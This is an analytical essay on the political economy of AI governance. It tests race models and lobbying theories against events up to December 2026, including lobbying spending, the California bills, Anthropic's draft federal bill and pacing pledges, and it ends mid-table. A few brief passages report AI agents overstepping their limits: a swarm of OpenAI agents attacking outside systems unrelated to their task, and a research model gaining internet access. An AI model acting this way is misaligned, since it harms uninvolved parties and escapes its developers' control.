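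Another part of the agenda deals with domestic politics, including surveillance, inequality, job losses and public opinion. It presents regulation mainly as something voters might demand, perhaps too hastily after a frightening event. Dafoe asked whether politicians would start campaigning to regulate or tax AI companies. Neither this part nor the one on international political economy covers how the companies might lobby for rules that suit them.

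Some of the economic questions did lead to research. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, had already published *Deciphering China's AI Dream* in March 2018. The report examines Chinese industrial policy, specifically the government's plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ding compared the plan with China's earlier technology programmes and estimated that China's overall AI capacity was about half that of the United States. Zwetsloot listed the report among background readings that newcomers could skip at first.

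*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a government should treat something like oil or AI as strategic when it is important, private markets fail to account for its full value, and its benefits stay largely within the country. The last condition resembles Krugman's point that useful knowledge creates conflict between countries only if it stays within one country. In the same year, Cullen O'Keefe, another researcher in the group, examined how national security had affected American antitrust decisions. Both papers are political economy by any definition, though they are about what the state needs.

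### States, firms and researchers

The most thorough early study was Leung's doctoral thesis in international relations, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019). Leung asked what earlier attempts to control technologies can teach us about AI, a question that also appears in the security part of Dafoe's agenda. Leung called AI a strategic general purpose technology, meaning one that could be worth a great deal of money and substantially affect national security, and argued that the politics of such technologies follow a historical pattern that can be used to forecast what will happen with AI.

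The model has three actors, each with goals, resources and constraints. The goals stay the same, but the resources and constraints change as the technology matures.

| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Economic growth, military leadership, lower risk | Profit | Research |
| **Research funding** | Resource, weakening | Resource, growing | Constraint, steady |
| **Ability to innovate** | Resource, weakening | Resource, growing | Resource, weakening |
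| **Law** | Resource, growing | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing |
| **Public concern** | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing | Resource, steady |

In Armstrong's race model, a state would be one more team that wants to win. Leung gives the state three goals that can conflict. For example, selling a technology abroad brings in money but may also help an enemy. Leung also adds researchers, who depend on governments and companies for money but have principles of their own, such as openness, and can sometimes turn public concern into political pressure.

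A technology passes through three phases. During emergence and promise, governments pay for most of the research because it is too uncertain for private investors. During commercialisation and proliferation, start-ups appear, private investment rises sharply and the technology spreads around the world. The armed forces become more interested, and people begin to worry about misuse. During consolidation and contestation, a few firms come to dominate the market and their disputes with the state get worse. An accident or attack typically sets off this phase by frightening the public and giving the government momentum to regulate.

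Leung calls a relationship a synergy if two actors want compatible things and one can supply what the other lacks. For example, the state needs advanced technology that it cannot build, and firms can build it and want to be paid. In a conflict, the actors' goals clash and at least one actor can obstruct the other. For instance, firms want to sell worldwide, and the state can forbid it. Both relationships grow stronger as the technology matures, so a state comes to depend on the same firms that it increasingly tries to restrict.

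### Three technologies, three histories

Leung considered seven technologies and chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, all as developed in the United States, because they scored highest overall for economic value, importance to security and range of uses. Leung excluded microprocessors because they were rated low on importance to security. That rating is strange, given that the American armed forces were major early buyers of integrated circuits. Excluding microprocessors also meant that the thesis had no detailed history of the hardware on which AI runs.

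Aerospace began as a defence technology, and the government paid for most of the early research. Private investment partly replaced this money after the Cold War, but the companies still needed government contracts. Even newer firms such as SpaceX and Blue Origin competed with Boeing and Lockheed Martin for NASA contracts. This dependence gave the state more power than the model predicted. When American leaders began to see China as a threat in space, Congress tightened controls on satellite exports against the industry's interests.

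Biotechnology developed in universities, with public money but little direction from the government. The patent ruling in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* encouraged companies to invest, and they were soon spending far more than the state. An international ban on biological weapons discouraged military interest for decades. The American government became much more concerned about misuse after the anthrax attacks of 2001. It restricted foreign researchers' access to some work and set up a board to advise on experiments that could also be useful to terrorists.

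Cryptography developed inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States. Academics such as Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford then advanced it independently and in public. The NSA asked researchers to submit papers for review before publication, used a secrecy law to seize patents and promoted weaker encryption standards. It soon accepted that it could not stop researchers from publishing and turned its attention to commercial products. In the 1990s, companies pushed successfully for looser export controls on those products.

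The model implies seven relationships between pairs of actors. Here is how they fared in the three cases.

| Expected as the technology matures | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state depends more on firms' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state tries harder to stop firms from spreading it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firms face more public anger for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |
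| State support matters less to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state tries harder to stop researchers from spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firms support researchers more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | No | Yes | No |

Sixteen of the 21 entries match the model, but this is a weaker test than it seems. Leung built the model from earlier literature and "general intuition" and refined it somewhat using the cases, so part of the match comes from fitting the model to them. Three of the four relationships that held in every case would also follow from the fact that companies spend more on a technology once it becomes profitable. The state's growing effort to stop firms from spreading the technology is more informative, because a government that only wanted economic growth would have encouraged exports.

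Leung explained most of the misses by three factors the model left out. The first was whether a technology began with defence or civilian aims, which affected what the state cared about and when. The second was how much the industry needed the state as a customer. The aerospace industry could not survive without government contracts, so hardly anyone was surprised or angry when it accepted them. The third was how visible a firm was to the public. Apple and Google publicly refused to give the NSA access to user data, while less familiar service providers cooperated.

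These explanations are plausible, but Leung found them by looking at the failures, and three cases are too few to test them. Leung acknowledges that the evidence could not settle some of the further effects of a technology's origins, and says little about what would happen in a country with a different relationship between business and government, such as China.

### What the thesis forecast for AI

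Leung placed AI in the second phase from 2013 onwards and classified it as a technology with civilian origins. Private funding had already overtaken public funding. In 2017, Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.9 billion. The US government's 2019 budget included $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the company figures cover all their research, not just AI. Congress had barely discussed AI before 2016, but its members introduced six bills on the subject in 2017 and 2018.

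If AI followed the earlier technologies, the disputes of the third phase were still to come. The thesis makes three main forecasts:

1. The state will place more legal restrictions on AI firms, especially through export controls, and mainly for reasons of national security.
2. AI firms will split into those that refuse on ethical grounds to work with the state and those that sell to it willingly, with little public backlash.
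3. AI researchers will lose political influence.

The first forecast contradicted a common view that AI companies had become too powerful to regulate, but it does not imply that the controls would work well. Conflict over the spread of technology grows as the model's third phase approaches, so firms would probably resist the controls. The histories of satellites and cryptography also suggest that controls would have only a limited effect on software. A government can stop a satellite from leaving the country, but the NSA could not keep mathematical ideas from spreading, and it eventually lost much of its control over commercial encryption too. This suggests that export controls on AI would work better on physical equipment than on programs and published research.

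Leung's second forecast, drawn from the uneven treatment of firms in the case studies, was that firms would disagree because their customers and employees would tolerate different things. A company with millions of ordinary users has a reputation to protect, while a contractor that few people have heard of can sell to the armed forces without much trouble. This forecast differs from the two main alternatives: race models, in which firms with the same payoffs behave in the same way, and theories of lobbying, in which firms disagree when a rule or contract helps some of them more than others.

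The third forecast, that researchers would lose power, was the boldest at the time. Employees of AI companies had recently protested against their employers' work, and many observers saw researchers as increasingly powerful. Leung attributed this power largely to a shortage of talent. Leung expected the power to fade as more people entered the field, as companies moved from basic research to products and as the state became more willing to restrict what researchers could do.

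All three forecasts have exceptions. If the state became as important a customer for AI as it was for rockets, its power would grow and fewer firms could afford to refuse its contracts. If talent stayed scarce, researchers could keep their influence for longer. The cases also differed in whether researchers sided with their employers. In biotechnology they argued with companies about patents and openness, whereas in cryptography they mostly joined them against the government. A forecast about researchers as a group could therefore be right about their influence on the state and wrong about their influence on firms, or the reverse.

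Leung wrote these forecasts down in 2019, so they deserve more credit if they come true than predictions derived today from Stigler or Krugman. However, they are broad. The first forecast is useful because it emphasizes export controls and national security, since a forecast of "more restrictions" alone would be true of almost any growing industry.

### The missing half

Leading figures in early AI governance knew about this work, so the field had at least heard of political economy. Leung's examiners, Gillian Hadfield (who co-wrote the OpenAI paper on cooperation) and Dafoe, helped refine the forecasts. Culpepper, whose research on quiet politics explains how business gets its way when voters aren't watching, had assessed the project at an earlier stage. Leung thanked Zwetsloot and Ding, among other colleagues. GovAI's website carries the abstract of *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*,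 which includes short versions of the forecasts.

But the thesis draws on only part of it. Its review of earlier theory concentrates on whether multinational companies have weakened the state. It discusses Raymond Vernon, who in 1971 described national sovereignty as "at bay", and Susan Strange, who thought that markets had become the masters of governments. It also cites Evans and Weiss, but not Olson or Stigler. It mentions only in a single clause that companies might capture governments.

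In Leung's model, law is a resource that belongs to the state and a constraint on everybody else, since only the state can pass legislation. This describes legal authority correctly, but Stigler argued that industries use that authority for their own purposes, so he would have counted law among the resources of a well-organised firm. Leung knew that companies try to influence rules and mentioned lobbying in a footnote, and the cryptography case shows them winning a fight over export controls. But the model does not include a company that wants a new restriction because it would hurt a competitor.

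Early AI governance contained some political economy but made little use of it. Its main agenda included questions about national champions, state control and rivalry between countries, which led to several studies. The field paid much less attention to lobbying and regulatory capture, even in work on companies and regulation such as the OpenAI paper.

The researchers' backgrounds probably explain some of this. Many of them came from international relations, where the state is a natural starting point, and their agenda gave priority to extreme risks such as war between great powers. In 2018 there was also little AI regulation for companies to capture, which was a reasonable excuse for not having studied the lobbying. But the researchers could have used Stigler's and Olson's theories to predict it.

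## Did AI firms behave as either approach predicted?

Fourteen of the earlier predictions concern firms, and Leung's thesis adds a forecast about their researchers. The table shows a grade for each, based on the evidence up to early December 2026. "Undecided" means the evidence is thin or mixed.

| Approach | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Race models | Firms with a close rival take less care than firms with a wide lead | Undecided |
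| | Safety gets worse as serious competitors enter | Undecided |
| | When one firm lowers its standards, the others follow | Undecided |
| | Firms that fear disaster back a strict safety floor but won't adopt it alone | Failed until mid-2026, undecided since |
| | Monitoring changes little unless the penalty reaches the prize | Undecided |
| | Firms set up shared standards and joint safety work | Borne out |
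| Lobbying and capture | Developers outspend the people they affect, and the richest pay most | Borne out |
| | Developers seek public money, control of entry, and help with complements or against substitutes | Borne out for money and complements, undecided for the rest |
| | Large firms back costly rules that hurt small rivals, and small firms take the other side | Failed |
| | Firms weaken, delay or override rules that give them no advantage | Borne out |
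| | Safety laws pass more easily with both moral and commercial backers | Undecided |
| | Firms win more often when few people are watching | Borne out |
| | Governments without experts depend on developers' own tests | Undecided |
| | Developers get less when other organised groups stand to lose | Undecided |
| Leung | AI researchers lose political influence | Failed so far |

Theories of lobbying explain better than race models how companies have treated laws. Most of the race models' predictions about safety remain unresolved because the leading companies have loosened some precautions while adding others.

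### Who spent the money?

Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). The AI developers are catching up with the older technology companies. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of the year and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in previous years. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most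 of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

The richest firms spend the most on lobbying, as Olson expected. The totals cover all of a company's lobbying, so only part of Meta's spending went to AI.

Campaign spending fits Olson's theory less neatly, because AI money went to both sides. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. An OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors supplied much of the funding for the largest super PAC network, Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the network aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. Its main opponent, Public First, favours stronger rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

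*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracks the two networks' spending, and *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the main figures. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (about 42 percent) to support or oppose Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it had reported $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.

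*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) reports that most Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost. Democrats did well across the country, so these defeats are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI money. The decision to hold back is better evidence for Culpepper's theory that business loses ground when voters pay attention. But Bores's defeat is evidence against it, because his primary was probably the most widely reported AI contest of the year.

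Companies also sought several of the favours on Stigler's list. Digi.no mentions lobbying over data centres, which are a complement to AI models. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. This would combine two of the favours, public money and help with a complement.

The evidence that AI firms sought to limit entry is weaker. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, but in 2025 he told them that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. An industry that wanted the entry controls Stigler described would probably not have reversed its position so quickly. Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking such controls in a different form. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the company's proposals to drug makers designing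 an approval process too expensive for generic drugs, and predicts that open models would suffer most. The accusation is reasonable because open models are the main substitute for what Anthropic sells, but no such restriction has become law.

### Who wanted a strict rule?

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If they believed it, race models imply that their companies would have welcomed a strict law that bound all of them.

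In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have penalized them for severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would drive companies out of California and that Congress should write such rules instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

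SB 1047 covered any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it by moving to Texas if it still sold to Californians. The argument for a federal law is stronger because such a law would bind more rivals. But in its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the government. A company worried only about rivals who escape the rules would have asked for a binding national rule. OpenAI's position looks much more like the deregulation that Carpenter and Moss expect firms to seek.

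Anthropic's behavior was closer to the race prediction but still did not fit it well. The company asked California's legislators to remove penalties from the bill that could apply before any harm had occurred, and after they amended it, Anthropic said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called the company "ambivalent" about the bill in a post that The Code reproduces. Anthropic firmly supported SB 53, a lighter California law of 2025 that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In the race model a firm gains more from a strict law than from a weak one, so Anthropic's preference was the opposite of the one predicted.

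In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that policymakers had seen AI as an ordinary technology, so safety advocates asked only for the modest rules that seemed possible. This explanation is plausible for 2024 and 2025, but less convincing for October 2026, when a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked to Politico.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) describes the terms of Anthropic's draft bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their independent evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The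 bill would also override some state rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under current law.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates reacted angrily. Six weeks later, Amodei published a stronger set of principles. In the passage on state laws, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei calls for any federal bill to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and for developers to remain liable for careless harm.

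Culpepper's theory fits this episode well. When few people knew of the draft, it resembled what a commercial developer would want, and publicity then moved the company towards stricter rules. The fit isn't perfect, because Anthropic says the draft followed a policy framework it had been promoting since June.

### Exemptions, delays and the federal bills

A dominant firm that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would oppose exemptions for small companies. According to Lawfare, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both reserve their main duties for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei says in his post that it had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold. He had a reason to stress this, because he was replying to critics who had accused the company of regulatory capture (Fortune, 2026). Whatever his motive, the exemptions are in the laws, and Salop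 and Scheffman's theory can't explain why Anthropic would want them.

A political economy account can explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047. It would also predict that start-ups supported the bill, but many start-up founders and investors fought it too. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them. One possible reason is that a large supplier can pass its obligations on to the small companies that build on its models.

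The contrast between the two California bills is some evidence for Yandle's theory that laws need both moral and commercial supporters, since SB 53 passed with a leading developer's backing. However, SB 1047 failed even though Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, had supported it.

European companies and their American competitors put more effort into narrowing and delaying the EU's AI Act than into replacing it. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had asked EU officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The French developer Mistral lobbied against binding rules for the large models it builds. In 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, granted much of that delay by moving the duties for high-risk systems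 to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act covers anyone who sells in the EU, so competition from rivals who escape the rule can't fully explain the opposition. Such rivals matter more to Airbus, which competes with factories outside Europe, than to Mistral in its home market. The delay doesn't show that the safety-floor prediction failed, because the postponed duties concern uses such as hiring and credit. A company can fear a runaway AI without wanting more paperwork for recruitment software. The delay doesn't prove capture either, since European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed.

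American companies had less success with the most public version of the same strategy. A 2025 proposal in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Amodei opposed it publicly, as did state officials, child-safety groups and musicians worried about AI imitating their voices, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Stigler and Peltzman would expect developers to lose ground against such organised opponents, but a single defeat cannot show that they usually do.

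None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December there were three substantial proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Other main features |
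|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The last two became public in the first days of December, so it is too early to know how companies will lobby on them, but that lobbying should be the best test yet of the safety-floor prediction. Amodei's November principles include evaluators inside companies, government power to block models and a limit on how quickly AI can improve AI. The SAFE AI draft would therefore give Anthropic much of what its chief executive says he wants. If Anthropic and OpenAI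 work to pass those parts intact, the evidence for the race models will be considerably stronger than it is now.

### What do companies tell regulators?

Lobbying records show how much companies spend but not what they tell officials. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the public written comments that US agencies invite before they act. They tested a version of the information theory of capture, in which companies gain influence by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

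The researchers found 40 requests for comment on AI from 10 federal agencies, counting only those to which the government later responded. They removed short comments, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which reduced the total from 13,698 comments to 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against 107 comments they had marked by hand. They then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

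Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Companies may be leaving the formal arguments to their associations.

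Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work either. Of all self-citations, 55 percent came from 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. The paper's table shows that universities produced 40 percent of the research businesses cited, while businesses produced only 16 percent. This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did stand out for their preprints, which had not yet gone through peer review. These made up 64 percent of the businesses' own papers, compared with 39 percent for universities.

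This is good evidence that companies don't overwhelm regulators with citations in public comments, but it doesn't show that they lack influence. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any citation affected a rule, because many of the requests have not led to a rule. A company that can brief an official in person also has less need for citations. We can learn little about ordinary people from the sample, because they wrote most of the short comments that the study excluded.

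### Did competition make companies less careful?

Two developers have written race-to-the-bottom reasoning into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models until it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic has also argued, according to Fudan University's summary of its position, that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

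Testing may also have become less thorough. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups got to test new models from months to days, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both statements could be true, and outsiders can't easily compare a short automated test with a long manual one. Employees' testimony is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

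There is also evidence of restraint. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

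Han's model of the race could explain those pauses. In that model, developers become careful once a setback is likely enough, even if no rule requires it, and OpenAI had just had several setbacks. In one, a swarm of its agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task.

Anthropic's latest delay had no such trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company would put off pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

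*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the forecasting group AI Futures Project of how much time such measures would gain. All are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
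| 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. Lifland thinks the model understates it slightly. Using the group's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They point out that research can continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

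The pretraining delay is weak evidence against a race to the bottom because it barely slows Anthropic down and so does little to weaken its position in the race. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though a share price can move for many reasons in one morning. Pausing the release of new models is stronger evidence because it affects sales.

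The waiting period matches part of the safety-floor prediction almost exactly. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14 if it acts alone. This is roughly how we would expect a racing firm that fears a disaster to behave. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate, and it may well be.

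It is still unclear whether a wide lead makes firms more careful. Anthropic was widely seen as ahead in late 2026 when it delayed its model, which fits Armstrong's formula. But Anthropic had also held back Claude when the company was a newcomer, and OpenAI paused training while it was losing ground. The effect of more competitors is even harder to isolate, because new laws, better tests and more dangerous models arrived in the same years.

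### A safety agreement or a cartel?

Companies have cooperated on safety more than the simplest two-laboratory game would predict. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A joint slowdown would be much more ambitious, and in September 2026 the question of whether it would be legal reached a court.

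*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) set off the dispute on 12 September. The essay proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, since some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support. Amodei suggested that the US government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

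Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already spoken against slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to all of the racers, so in a slower race it would lose customers without getting any of the benefits a racer would. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

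Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying customers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argue the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a subscription worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the July employee statement as evidence of earlier coordination. They object to a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

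This is a real risk under American law. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including some agreements to restrict output. Lawfare warns that a pause could fall into that category. It quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These details would make a pause more likely to hold but also make it look more like a cartel. Three executives publicly agreeing with a competitor's essay falls far short of such a detailed agreement, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove there was an agreement at all.

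Felstead (2025) had already argued, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of antitrust law could deter useful cooperation such as joint testing. Another analysis in Lawfare makes the modest proposal that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research before condemning it. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce (November 2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* took a similar view, opposing a formal exemption but welcoming guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

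Race models and theories of lobbying can both explain why companies would want this agreement. In the game between Lab A and Lab B, a binding promise to be careful raises each payoff from 1 to 2, but the numbers don't show where the gain comes from. Suppose each laboratory spends $10 billion a year on training, mainly to keep level with the other. If both cut this to $6 billion, they stay level and each saves $4 billion. They would save this money even if their models were harmless and the agreement prevented no disaster, and customers would get worse products.

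Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company asking everyone to slow down was ahead at the time. This seems to fit both political economy and Armstrong's model, in which the leader can gain the most from a safety rule.

The design of a slowdown would be more revealing than the motives behind it. A cartel would want to bind the companies that are catching up, which would otherwise take its customers, but in the post that The Code reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic would prefer to limit only the very best models. Penalties would matter as well. Amodei uses bank supervisors as a model for outside evaluators, but Karpf (2026) objects in a shorter companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that these supervisors have an effect only because the state can punish a bank. Han's thresholds support this objection, since monitoring that doesn't threaten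 the prize hardly affects a short race. But the evaluators have only just started work, so there are no results to judge.

### Did AI researchers lose their influence?

Leung forecast in 2019 that researchers would lose political influence, but they have since shown considerable power at least once. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, which he did within days. The employees were supporting an executive against a board that had its own safety concerns.

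Attempts to restrain companies took longer to have an effect. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. The following year, SB 53 gave some of these employees whistleblower protection, although legislators had other reasons to include it.

The July 2026 statement was about a hundred times larger and went further, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. By September, Amodei had adopted its name for the goal and the heads of three competitors had agreed with him. By December, the SAFE AI draft would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. But Amodei attributes his change of mind to the acceleration of AI research and the attack by OpenAI's agents, so the statement may have influenced his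 wording more than his decision. It also put little burden on employers, since it asked the government to act and did not ask any company to stop. Some of the signatories, such as Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, are among the best-known people in the industry and hardly represent ordinary staff.

Researchers have not faded from politics, though, and Leung said they would not if talent stayed scarce. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost every time, he writes, those companies then took more interest in the practice. He is praising his own strategy, but it could work only if companies still compete hard for researchers. That competition may not last, because the July signatories expect AI to automate their own work.

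## Did states behave as either approach predicted?

The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but since 2025 it has allowed some of those sales in return for a share of the revenue. Neither a desire to win the race nor obedience to chip companies can by itself explain both policies, since the first would rule out letting a rival buy faster chips and the second would rule out the restrictions. The grades below follow the same rules as those for firms.

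| Approach | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Race models | States loosen safety rules when a hostile rival is close | Undecided |
| | States reject one-sided restraint but accept limits they can check on both sides | First half borne out, second half untested |
| Industrial policy | Governments support their AI industries even against an ally's companies | Borne out |
| | States promote AI through the institutions they already have | Undecided |
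| | Chip subsidies provoke subsidies elsewhere, and governments keep paying | Borne out so far |
| | Governments spend more on chipmakers and leading developers than on adoption | Borne out in the United States, undecided in China |
| | US security agencies buy from and invest in AI firms without owning them, on terms that suit the firms | Borne out on ownership, failed on terms |
| | Export controls stay narrower than security officials want | Borne out in 2025, undecided since |
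| | Threatened but united states raise research spending the most | Undecided |
| | Industrial policy works better under capable, independent agencies | Undecided |
| | AI raises productivity late, and most where many people can adapt it | Undecided |
| Leung | The state restricts AI firms, mainly through export controls and for national security | Borne out for chips, not for models |
| | Firms split over military work, and willing sellers face little backlash | Borne out on the split, failed on the backlash |
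| | The state tries harder to stop researchers from spreading knowledge | Undecided, with early evidence in favour |

### Four years of chip controls

Nvidia, an American company whose main manufacturer is in Taiwan, designs most of the chips used to train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which of these chips can be exported to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers the first three years of the history below.

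| Date | What the US government did | Effect on trade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | Tighter |
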